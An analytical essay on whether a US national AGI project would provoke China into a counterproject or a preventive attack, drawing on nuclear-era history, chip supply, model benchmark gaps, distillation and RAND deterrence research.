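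In October 1957 Khrushchev went much further and promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. Shen and Xia argue that he needed Mao's support in Soviet power struggles, whereas an earlier historian, Victor Gobarev, attributed the promise to Khrushchev's romantic belief in world revolution. Hundreds of Soviet specialists went to China (640 according to Russian sources, more than 1,000 according to a Chinese official's recollection). Moscow still withheld its most advanced work. Its weapon designers could discuss only a bomb design from 1951, and each could lecture only on the part he had worked on.

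The partnership broke down after China shelled the island of Jinmen, off Taiwan, in 1958 without consulting Moscow. The Chinese also delayed handing over a captured American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study, and delivered it without a crucial sensor. Khrushchev decided to withhold the bomb model, which had been in guarded railway cars for about six months. Moscow told Beijing in a letter of 20 June 1959 that the delivery might upset the test-ban talks with the West. By 23 August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear specialists had left.

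Soviet aid to China expanded even after Chinese leaders spoke lightly about nuclear war, which is often given as another reason the aid ended. The Wilson Center records that a Chinese ambassador told a Soviet official in early 1955 that China could withstand 100 million casualties or more. Mao gave a similar speech in 1957, and aid expanded after both. Soviet officials collected such remarks after their specialists had left China, perhaps to justify a decision made on other grounds.

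The withdrawal hurt. Of 30 nuclear industrial projects that the Soviets had promised to help build, only nine were complete by September 1960, and another nine had to shut down for lack of equipment and materials. China's leaders planned to have bombs in stock within eight years and gave the first one the code name 596, after the month of the Soviet letter. They tested it on 16 October 1964, a little over five years later. (American officials had considered attacking the programme before then.)

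Chinese histories emphasise what the country achieved alone, but Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet agreements, though the Soviet withdrawal may have strengthened Mao's resolve. The evidence for their claim about aid is much better than for the one about resolve, because they can count the reactors, blueprints and trained engineers, whereas Mao was already determined in 1955. Aleksei Brezhnev, a Soviet diplomat in Beijing at the time, later called the refusal to deliver the model bomb a blunder that cost Moscow its leverage and came too late to stop the project. Exclusion did not cause China's programme, but it slowed the programme down and changed its form.

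### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, thinks the age of AI needs strategic doctrine and arms control like those that stabilised the Cold War. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is more sceptical of the comparison. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of it: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, whereas the heads of AI companies decide which models to release. She grants that the comparison highlights the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But she argues that the harm from a released model comes later, when people misuse it, and that giving the public a powerful and improvable tool has no nuclear equivalent.

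Soviet engineers could not use American bombs, but foreign companies can often use American AI models, study their answers and use those answers to train their own systems. A national AGI project that ended public releases would take away something outsiders already have. Its effect might resemble that of the 1946 McMahon Act, which cut off Britain's access to American nuclear information, more than the Manhattan Project's effect on Stalin.

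Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, objects that comparing the AI race to the Manhattan Project is comforting, because people who do so rarely dwell on Hiroshima and know that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. He thinks the comparison hides how new the present situation is, above all its political economy. His *Financial Times* column contrasts a government programme run by scientists, soldiers and officials with a race run by businessmen who have enormous conflicts of interest and depend on Wall Street. He also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

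Tooze's economic argument fits today's race between companies better than it fits a national AGI project, which would put officials back in charge. Even then, investors would hold the companies' debt and expect a return. The nuclear build-up also faced commercial pressure. In his column, Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and says that the contractors who received much of it worked hard to keep Washington on alert.

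AI's commercial value also changes an excluded power's calculation. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in a year, according to *Are you really in a race?*, and the bombs it made had no customers. A rival AI industry, unlike a rival bomb, can sell its products, so China would have reasons to build one even if Washington offered it a full partnership. Former deputy secretary of energy Daniel Poneman argued in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that governments had already lost the chance to monopolise the technology. Chinese companies already do AI research, so an American project could only provoke China into reorganising that research or speeding it up.

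The Manhattan Project was also more secret than AI development is now. Stalin learned from spies that a bomb was possible, and the rest of the world learned it from Hiroshima. AI companies announce their progress several times a year, and a sudden shock is less likely as long as they keep doing so. If a national project went silent, foreign researchers would notice, as Flerov did.

Chips could make exclusion more effective than it was in the 1940s. The scarce material then was uranium, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the best ore. He expected the Soviets to need up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he thought they had little uranium, but they found enough in Central Asia and Eastern Europe. Advanced chips are harder to get elsewhere because only a few companies can make them or the machines that print their circuits. A country also needs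 chips to run AI after training it, and it must keep buying newer ones to stay competitive. An outsider without a good supply might fall further behind than Britain or China did, which would make theft or sabotage more tempting.

The two races also end differently, if the AI race ends at all. Dan Wang, a China analyst quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage and sees no race with a clear end point. A nuclear test had a definite date, and a state that came second still gained most of the protection that a bomb offers. The nuclear cases don't show whether second place in AI would be worth as much, because AI might help design better AI, which a bomb could not do for bombs.

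### What carries over

In the nuclear cases, former partners kept the knowledge they had gained. The British physicist William Penney remembered how the American bomb worked, and China kept its trained engineers after the Soviets took their blueprints home. A partner expelled from an AGI consortium would likewise keep its researchers' knowledge, and perhaps a copy of the weights, but lose its reasons for restraint. The owners would have more control over a state they had never admitted, though they would have nothing to threaten to take away from it.

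The Soviet case also supports Karl Mueller's point that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. Soviet intelligence had described the bomb for years before Hiroshima made Stalin act. An AGI project might therefore provoke only a modest reaction until it produced something spectacular, such as a cyberattack that no human team could have carried out. Governments that had seemed unconcerned could then change course within weeks, as Stalin did.

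Estimates of a rival's progress are unreliable. The CIA was off by about four years in estimating when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, although uranium mines and reactors are much easier to detect than a better training method. The Manhattan Project began partly as a race against Germany, which never came close to building a bomb. An excluded power could make the same mistake and speed up its work to match an American project that was moving slowly or did not exist.

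## Would China answer with a national AGI project of its own?

An American project meant to buy time for testing would lose some of that time if it prompted China to speed up. Some people who have studied Chinese AI expect this, because they think the Chinese government is not now directing a race to AGI but would start one in response to a visible American project. Others think China is already racing and that the United States would therefore gain nothing by holding back.

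### What Beijing seems to want now

Kyle Chan told a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). They want AI in factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government offices, an aim he sees in both the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative. China's latest five-year plan does call for "extraordinary measures", but to break through American export controls, above all in semiconductors.

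Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AGI. But Chan thinks the industry as a whole is competing instead to make models cheaper to run, attract more users, and put AI into machines such as robots and cars, as he also wrote in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Guests on the podcast Your Undivided Attention gave a similar account, and added that companies, academics and officials all shape Chinese AI policy, rather than Xi Jinping simply dictating it.

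The case that China is already racing often rests on loose evidence. In The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), for example, the lessons are talent and steady research funding. China may well be better at both, but a government can fund science steadily without gathering its chips, researchers and secrets into one project. Some of the loudest warnings also came from companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and his company won several lucrative government contracts. His financial interest is a reason to ask for better evidence, though it does not make him wrong.

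In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on American laboratories to pace their progress. Beijing showed no wish to join in, and China Daily, a state newspaper, called his suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at the consultancy Trivium, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation, but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. If American laboratories paused, Chinese ones would probably carry on.

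The claim that China would not match an American pause is a good argument against pausing alone, but a poor one for a national project. If Washington left AI to its companies, they would go on developing models as they do now, and Beijing would have one less reason to put its own companies under state command. Someone can consistently believe that claim and also believe that an American national project would make China race harder.

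### What might change its course

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China in late 2024 and published notes on his conversations there, titled *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" could backfire*. He found considerable competence in AI, but little of the money or political will that a race to AGI would need. When he asked what might prompt the government to act, most people said they did not know. One suggestion was that a high-profile, state-led American project would be the fastest way, especially if its explicit goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for such a project might easily be self-defeating, and that if Washington went ahead anyway, it would need much stricter export restrictions.

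The best-known evidence that an American project would prompt a Chinese one is a guess by an unnamed person in a conversation where most of the others declined to guess. The guess is reasonable, but it is not a finding about Chinese policy.

The history of chipmaking machines is better evidence because China has already responded to exclusion there. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Washington began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block their sale to China, and ASML has never sold one there. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype could produce the right light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants chips from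 it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

The project is organised much like Los Alamos, and Reuters' sources called it China's version of the Manhattan Project. Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi who heads the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, runs the wider semiconductor strategy. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes involving thousands of engineers. Former ASML employees work under false names, and Huawei staff on semiconductor teams often sleep on site during the week.

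Chan believes American controls kicked China's semiconductor efforts "into high gear", but he also traces those efforts back decades, and in 2014 China had already set a goal of leading the industry by 2030. The pattern resembles that of China's atomic programme, in which exclusion changed the form and pace of a project the leadership already wanted.

The engineers in Shenzhen know that the lithography machine they are copying works, because ASML sells it. Nobody has shown that AGI can be built, so the announcement of an American AGI project might not prompt a Chinese effort on that scale.

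Chinese scholars who have commented on American plans sound less alarmed than Todd's informant might suggest. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li Yan (2025) takes Trump's science programme to be aimed at China, although the order names no country. Yet Li dismisses the comparison with the Manhattan Project as little more than a political rallying point. Li argues that the atomic bomb was a single breakthrough on a specific engineering problem, while AI advances through constant changes to data, algorithms and computing power, and that no country can now monopolise a technology. Li also expects cuts to research funding, an ageing power grid and disputes over data to slow the Americans down.

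If officials in Beijing agree with Li, they have little reason to copy an American national project, since the same objections would apply to a Chinese one. But Li was writing in English for foreign readers, and about a programme that does not aim at AGI. Li also directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which foreign researchers have long linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

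Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong sounds even more relaxed. According to Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he thinks China should keep approximate parity in the most urgent areas and has no need to "crush" its opponent. He also thinks huge state investment in basic research is uneconomic. But parity depends on how fast the rival moves. If an American project pulled far ahead, China would have to speed up to follow Huang's advice on parity, and might have to drop his advice on spending.

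### What documents and interviews can prove

In 2020, a reader of China's public plans could have learned that the country wanted its own chip industry, but not that the Shenzhen laboratory existed. Likewise, the absence of AGI from the main Chinese programmes is decent evidence that AGI is not a leading goal of the state, but much weaker evidence that China has no secret AGI programme.

Interviews have other limits. *Nathan Goes to China*, published by The Cognitive Revolution in July 2026, describes two weeks in Beijing and Shanghai. Its host says he met mostly English speakers, whom he considers a social class of their own, and he attributes nothing to anyone by name. *Mandate of AI*, the writer Afra Wang's reflections on visits to almost every major Chinese laboratory in spring 2026, offers a broader sample. Unlike many researchers in Silicon Valley, the people there did not seem to see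 themselves as responsible for the fate of humanity. That fits the view that Chinese laboratories are not on a national mission, but it is evidence only about the engineers. A few senior leaders would decide whether to start a counterproject, and none of the visitors interviewed them.

China's leaders may not yet have decided how they would answer an American AGI project, in which case they could not reveal their answer even in private. Visitors can still pick up the mood in which the decision would be made. A 2025 travel account on jasmi.news describes Chinese researchers in high spirits, with export controls only feeding their patriotism. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) adds a historical reason for this mood, which is that science and technology helped rescue China from foreign aggression and internal collapse. A government that remembers this could easily see an American bid for AI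 dominance as more than a commercial challenge.

### What a counterproject would need

Chips are the biggest obstacle. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives at a Beijing summit in January 2026 said American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times as large as China's. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Spending is part of the reason. According to Chan's testimony, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

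If China merged its AI companies in answer to an American merger, it might only restore the ratio of computing power that existed before. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10, each split equally among five companies. Each Chinese company then has 2 units to an American rival's 20, or a tenth as much. If only the American companies merged, each Chinese company would have a fiftieth as much as the American project. A merged Chinese project would bring the ratio back to a tenth, with 10 units against 100. If only the Chinese companies merged, their project would have half as much as each American company. These figures are invented, are at the favourable end of the executives' estimate, and assume that each country devotes all its computing power to the race.

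China could make more of its own AI chips. Domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of its AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Chinese foundries hope to raise their annual output of advanced wafers from 20,000 to 100,000 within one or two years. But without EUV machines, the foundries have to print each fine layer in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Each Huawei chip also performs worse than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity.

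China has also relied on foreign chips, some smuggled and some rented in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Washington has since tightened the rules on renting. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu, a leading Chinese laboratory, had postponed releases for lack of chips.

Electricity would be much less of a problem. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. But Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, points out in a December 2026 essay that electricity cannot replace missing chips. It lets China run less efficient chips at a tolerable price, which helps but will not close the gap.

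Qian breaks down what she calls the "but China" bundle, the claims about Chinese strength that Americans use to argue against regulating AI or slowing it down. Some are about AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data), and others are about its results (commercial success, the use of open models, and the spread of AI through the economy). She thinks Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

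Talent gives China no great advantage. Famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Salaries at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of American ones, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Data gives China no great advantage either, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the web and laboratories in both countries train largely on the same material.

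When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Her essay is good evidence that China would struggle to win a race to AGI, but it doesn't show that China would stay out of one. A country that is behind may try harder, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb in 1945, when it had fewer advantages than China has now.

Of the things a national AGI project needs, the Chinese state could most easily supply central direction. China has more than 1,100 language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, and their makers are in a price war that may keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. Some companies might therefore welcome a merger. The state has mobilised Huawei, research institutes and thousands of engineers to work on lithography, and it could do the same for AGI. But centralising the work would remove some of the competition that has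 produced good models with few chips.

If the American government took over AGI development in 2027 or 2028, as Aschenbrenner predicted, China would have to start a project of its own before the Shenzhen machines could make advanced chips in quantity. Until then, the project would depend on inferior domestic chips and whatever foreign chips China could smuggle or buy.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

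Analysts measure the gap between Chinese and American models in two ways, and the results seem to contradict each other. Some count the months until a Chinese model matches an earlier American one. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests, and the American standards agency NIST made a similar estimate for one DeepSeek model, reported by Inc. Russia. Others compare scores at one moment. Caixin Global (2026) reported the comparison in Stanford University's AI Index, and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* covered one by Bloomberg Intelligence. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) described a British and American government test of hacking skills.

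| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index (Epoch AI) | 2023 to December 2025 | Seven months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Stanford AI Index (Caixin Global) | April 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| NIST test of DeepSeek V4 Pro (Inc. Russia) | April 2026 | About eight months |
| Hacking test of Kimi K3 (Shen) | July 2026 | 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 for top American models |
| LiveBench scores (Mint) | September 2026 | 81.1 against 83.4, or about 3 percent |
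| Several estimates (Tom's Hardware) | November 2026 | Six to nine months |

A 3 percent gap and an eight-month gap can both be accurate. When most good models score around 80 on a test, a few points may represent half a year of work, and a test that is too easy for all of them won't show the difference at all. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was only 2.3 points behind Anthropic's model on LiveBench but came sixth. The gap was much larger on the hacking test, which was harder. The gap in months is more useful for judging how long a project could spend on safety tests.

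It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent in the autumn. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models (which anyone can download, and many of which are Chinese) had trailed by an average of four months since January. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth on one widely used ranking between July and mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November the best Chinese model had 47 points on the same ranking and the best American model had 65, although the ranking's makers had changed their method in the meantime.

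These figures all describe models that outsiders can test. A secret American project would hide the leading score, leaving Beijing to estimate the gap from rumours.

### Copying, stealing and giving away

The cheapest way for a government to catch up without building everything itself is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic published a report attributing large-scale distillation campaigns to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind documented similar campaigns. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to it. China has also begun to argue that a ban would be an unfair trading practice.

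Distillation explains only part of China's progress. Chan thinks it can improve a model only so far, and says American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. Graham Webster of Stanford makes the same point in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*. Chinese laboratories also need continued access to American models to distil them. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and American companies increasingly hide the intermediate reasoning that makes a model's answers so useful for training. A national project with no public product would prevent others from distilling its models this way.

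Stealing the weights would then look more attractive, because it is the one shortcut that still works when the leader stops selling access. It also avoids the computing needed for training, which matters most to a country short of chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. That claim is about spies' access and does not prove that anyone has taken a model. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts and leaders from industry and government, who ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security.

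The best-documented thefts are of trade secrets. In 2019 the lithography company ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing them. He declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to work in Beijing with government support. The case suggests that courts can do little once the knowledge has left. Reuters' sources also thought that reverse-engineering the EUV machine would have been nearly impossible without ASML veterans, most of whom may have broken no law by changing employers. An AGI project could likewise lose knowledge through its retired staff as well as through its servers.

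The third shortcut is to give models away. Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models. According to Trivium, about 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are now based on Chinese ones. Xi has promoted open-source AI, alongside the launch in Shanghai of a World AI Cooperation Organization. Webster argues that China already leads wherever users need a strong model they can run on their own machines without anyone's permission.

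Releasing models openly is an unusual counterproject for an excluded power because it does not require China to be first. It reduces what an American monopoly could charge and gives other countries that Washington left out a reason to side with Beijing. But it would do nothing to counter an American system far better than anything China could give away. Open releases help most while China is only months behind, and a successful AGI project might make that gap much longer.

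### Signs that a counterproject had begun

The most telling sign of a national project would be the movement of chips. Chinese chips now serve many companies, products and local governments. If the state moved them from firms with paying customers to one training run, those firms would delay products and the price of rented computing would rise. Export controls can have the same effects, as with Zhipu's reported delay, so analysts would have to find out where the chips went.

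A halt to open releases would also suggest a national AGI project, since a government trying to win a secret race would be unlikely to publish its best weights. But Schaefer thinks a major security incident could lead Beijing to close its models too, and to say little about what had happened. Outsiders might then think China was racing when it was acting out of fear of another incident.

If China began a secret AGI project, its leading researchers might stop publishing, leave their companies and stop attending conferences. Missing papers led the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to suspect an American atomic bomb project in 1942. Job offers with unusual salaries and vague descriptions would be another sign. Beijing's decision to block Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, shows that it already treats some AI companies as national assets, but a government could do that without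 any plan for AGI.

Political language might change before any of this. Chinese plans now describe applying AI to industry. If the Central Science and Technology Commission took charge of a programme for general intelligence, or censors began removing ordinary discussion of AGI, analysts would have reason to look more closely at the chips and the people.

Outside observers should not expect to detect a Chinese national AGI project quickly. China's lithography effort had been running for about six years when Reuters reported the prototype. A data centre large enough for a race to AGI is harder to hide than a laboratory, because satellite images can show its buildings and power lines, but they cannot show whether it is training a national AGI model or handling queries for a commercial app.

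## Would an excluded power attack the project before it succeeded?

China would struggle to win a race against an American project with many times its computing power. If Chinese leaders decided that they could neither catch up nor accept the result, they might consider a preventive attack, one made when no assault by the rival is imminent, to stop it from becoming stronger.

The RAND researchers who have studied the question most closely think war over AGI is unlikely. States have bombed, hacked and sabotaged nuclear programmes, but almost always in countries without nuclear weapons. This record is somewhat reassuring about missile strikes on American data centres, but much less so about covert sabotage, which governments have tried repeatedly and which has seldom led to war.

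### What a government would weigh

Two of those researchers, Burdette and Demelash, worked out which conditions push states towards preventive war and applied them to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their framework has four variables: the shift in the balance of power a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. The simple inequality given earlier includes all but the last.

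The expected shift matters most if it is large, fast and lasting. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI raises American growth to 30 percent a year while Chinese growth stays at 5 percent. If China gets AGI a year later and then grows just as fast, the American economy will have grown about 24 percent relative to China's, and the ratio will then hold steady. If China never gets it, the American economy will have grown more than eightfold relative to China's after ten years. A government that expects only a short delay can wait, but one that expects never to get AGI may feel it has to act.

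James Fearon, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason to expect a slower shift in power. AGI might produce a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, but an army could not use it until people had built factories, settled thousands of small design questions and reorganised units. Rivals could use that time to copy the idea or prepare for it.

How well an attack would work depends on the number of targets. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But a centralized project might put most of what matters in a few places.

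Suppose the project needs eight more months at full computing power, and that progress is proportional to computing power. If the chips are spread equally over ten data centres and an attack destroys three, the work takes 8 ÷ 0.7 = 11.4 months, a delay of about three and a half. If one site holds 80 percent of the chips and the attack destroys it, the work takes 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 months unless the owner replaces the lost chips, which it would try to do. If the government took over enough commercial chips to restore 70 percent of the original computing power within three months, the project would finish after about 13.6 months, a delay of about five and a half. Recent estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind, so even a successful strike on the main site might not put China ahead.

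RAND's remedy, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), is "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers". This would cost money, reduce efficiency somewhat, and mean giving up the single guarded site.

How much an attacker would lose depends on how the victim would retaliate. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that retaliating only against the attacker's AI sector might not be enough. A country losing the race might welcome the destruction of both sides' data centres, since it would have less to lose. The United States would therefore have to threaten something else China values. Mueller is also certain that a limited or ambiguous attack below some threshold would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure in advance where that threshold lies.

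Whether conflict looks inevitable depends partly on politics. Mueller mentions Japan, which attacked the much stronger United States in 1941 out of desperation. The Americans had cut off its oil, and Japanese leaders expected their position to get worse every month. American chip controls put a milder form of the same pressure on China, which can make chips of its own, whereas Japan had hardly any oil. But if Beijing already expected a war over Taiwan, it would have less reason to let the Americans get stronger first. Burdette and Demelash count the fear of excessive demands as part of whether conflict looks inevitable, so China would only need to expect an ultimatum, not an invasion.

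Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They kept that judgement in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It is a political judgement, since there are no past AGI races from which to calculate a frequency. It also covers only war, and an attack could be a good deal more likely, because an attack doesn't always start a war. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 without starting one.

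They also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A plausible explanation is that before AGI exists, an attacker has to guess its value, whereas the owner of a working system knows what it can do and may have better means of attack. One American analyst has argued that Washington should, in some circumstances, consider military strikes on the data centres of a Chinese AGI project even before it succeeds. A Chinese planner might reasonably conclude that China would be in more danger with a lagging counterproject than with none, or that it should hide the counterproject well.

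In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in July 2025, Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues looked beyond preventive attacks to other ways AI could cause a war. Mueller explains the basic reason for doubting that it will in his own essay. AI would first have to make leaders more interested in using force, for example by making them frightened, confused or overconfident, and deterrence would then have to fail. Rival states have had plenty of motives for war in the past 80 years but have seldom fought one.

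AI facilities could also become targets in a war that began over something else, such as Taiwan. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The bombing showed that a state without nuclear weapons may attack the data centres of a company from a nuclear power, although Iran was not trying to stop AGI and the buildings were outside American territory.

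### Why beliefs about AGI matter so much

All four variables concern leaders' expectations, which can be wrong. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. Persuading leaders that AGI will transform the world makes them more likely to consider an attack, but keeping quiet leaves them unprepared.

A national project would make the trap harder to avoid. Its supporters have to persuade Congress to spend a great deal of money, and their most persuasive argument, which Chinese officials can also read in the testimony, is that whoever gets AGI first will dominate.

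IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which examines the MAIM argument for deterrence by sabotage, separates the claim that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless from the claim that China would therefore attack. Chinese leaders might believe the first and still decide not to attack, because they thought an attack would fail or preferred a weak position to a war. Burdette and Demelash similarly say that leaders "might roll the iron dice" only if they also believe that they can avoid a general war. It is hard to hold both beliefs at once, since a government that thinks the Americans are about to become all-powerful has to trust them to respond to an attack with moderation.

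Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is uncertainty. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI, so they may assume the worst. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. A faster race might therefore be safer if governments could follow it through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs.

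A secret national project would not meet that condition. Kreps admits that a state that opens up may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not. Speed also has drawbacks, even when everybody can see it. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and a government in a hurry would face the same temptation.

Fast progress toward AGI would also leave nuclear forces less time to adapt. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy pointed out that nuclear deterrence has never ended coercion or even the risk of outright war. He and a colleague in the same interview worried more broadly that very fast progress in AI could open "windows of vulnerability" before governments had time to respond. So Kreps may be right that a long, murky approach to AGI is dangerous, but a short one would give a frightened government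 less time to find an alternative to attacking.

### When would a race not invite an attack?

Katzke and Futerman see more reason for alarm than the RAND researchers do, but their argument is conditional. They start from the usual case for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If these assumptions hold, they argue, a rival that cared about its survival would have good reason to attack. They make exceptions for a rival that does not understand what superintelligence would mean, does not know about the project, or thinks it can win the race.

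People in Beijing have heard the claims about superintelligence but seem not to believe them, so their apparent calm about American plans doesn't mean they are unaware. A single demonstration could change their minds, as Hiroshima changed Stalin's. Katzke and Futerman add that nobody can count on a rival's ignorance to prevent an attack while also arguing that the United States must race, because the argument for racing assumes that rivals know what is at stake.

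Secrecy looks even less reliable. Katzke and Futerman think the scale of the work would probably make the project impossible to hide, though a government could still hide its progress. Hiding progress might protect the project, because an attacker would not know when to strike, but it might also frighten a rival into striking early, as Kreps fears. Partial secrecy could easily be worse than either full secrecy or openness.

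A rival that expects to reach AGI first has no reason to attack a competing project. China is not in that position now, as some of its AI executives admit. But a rival that does not expect to win might still hold back because it would rather be a fast follower.

The argument also has a timing problem. It depends on a sudden leap in capability, which would make an attack most worthwhile but would give little warning. The rival would therefore have to attack while the project still looked like many others. It would need to be confident that a leap was coming, and might have to be confident more than once.

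Fear of nuclear retaliation might restrain a rival even if none of the three exceptions applied. Katzke and Futerman answer that the attack could be limited. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Its recent nuclear build-up has made some people doubt that promise, but China could keep it and still attack with hackers or conventional missiles. Washington would then have to decide whether to start a nuclear war over some destroyed buildings.

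Fearon's essay can support either answer. He compares wars between conventional powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, which the side willing to run the greater risk wins. North Korea is therefore fairly safe from invasion, despite being tiny beside its enemies. This should reassure China that it could resist an America with AGI, which weakens the motive for an attack. But if Chinese leaders were not reassured, they might also expect to prevail in a crisis over an attack, because they would risk more for their country's independence than the Americans would for a data centre.

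Fearon disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mostly about whether superintelligence could cancel a nuclear deterrent. If it can't, an excluded power doesn't need to attack, and much of the hurry to build superintelligence first is unnecessary too. People who want a national project because they think AGI would be decisive therefore cannot easily use Fearon's argument to show that China would tolerate the project.

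### How attacks on nuclear programmes turned out

Nuclear programmes offer the best record of how states behave when a rival is about to gain a powerful weapon. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that had no nuclear weapons. Their statistical tests found that a state was more likely to do so if it had already fought the other country, if the two had very different foreign policy interests, and if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. They concluded that states would accept substantial costs to stop a programme that seriously threatened them.

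On these criteria, the United States looks more likely to attack a Chinese AGI project than the reverse. The two countries fought each other in Korea and disagree about much, but only China is an autocracy. This prediction agrees with Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies. The criteria are weak evidence here, however, because Fuhrmann and Kreps studied targets without nuclear weapons, and both countries have them.

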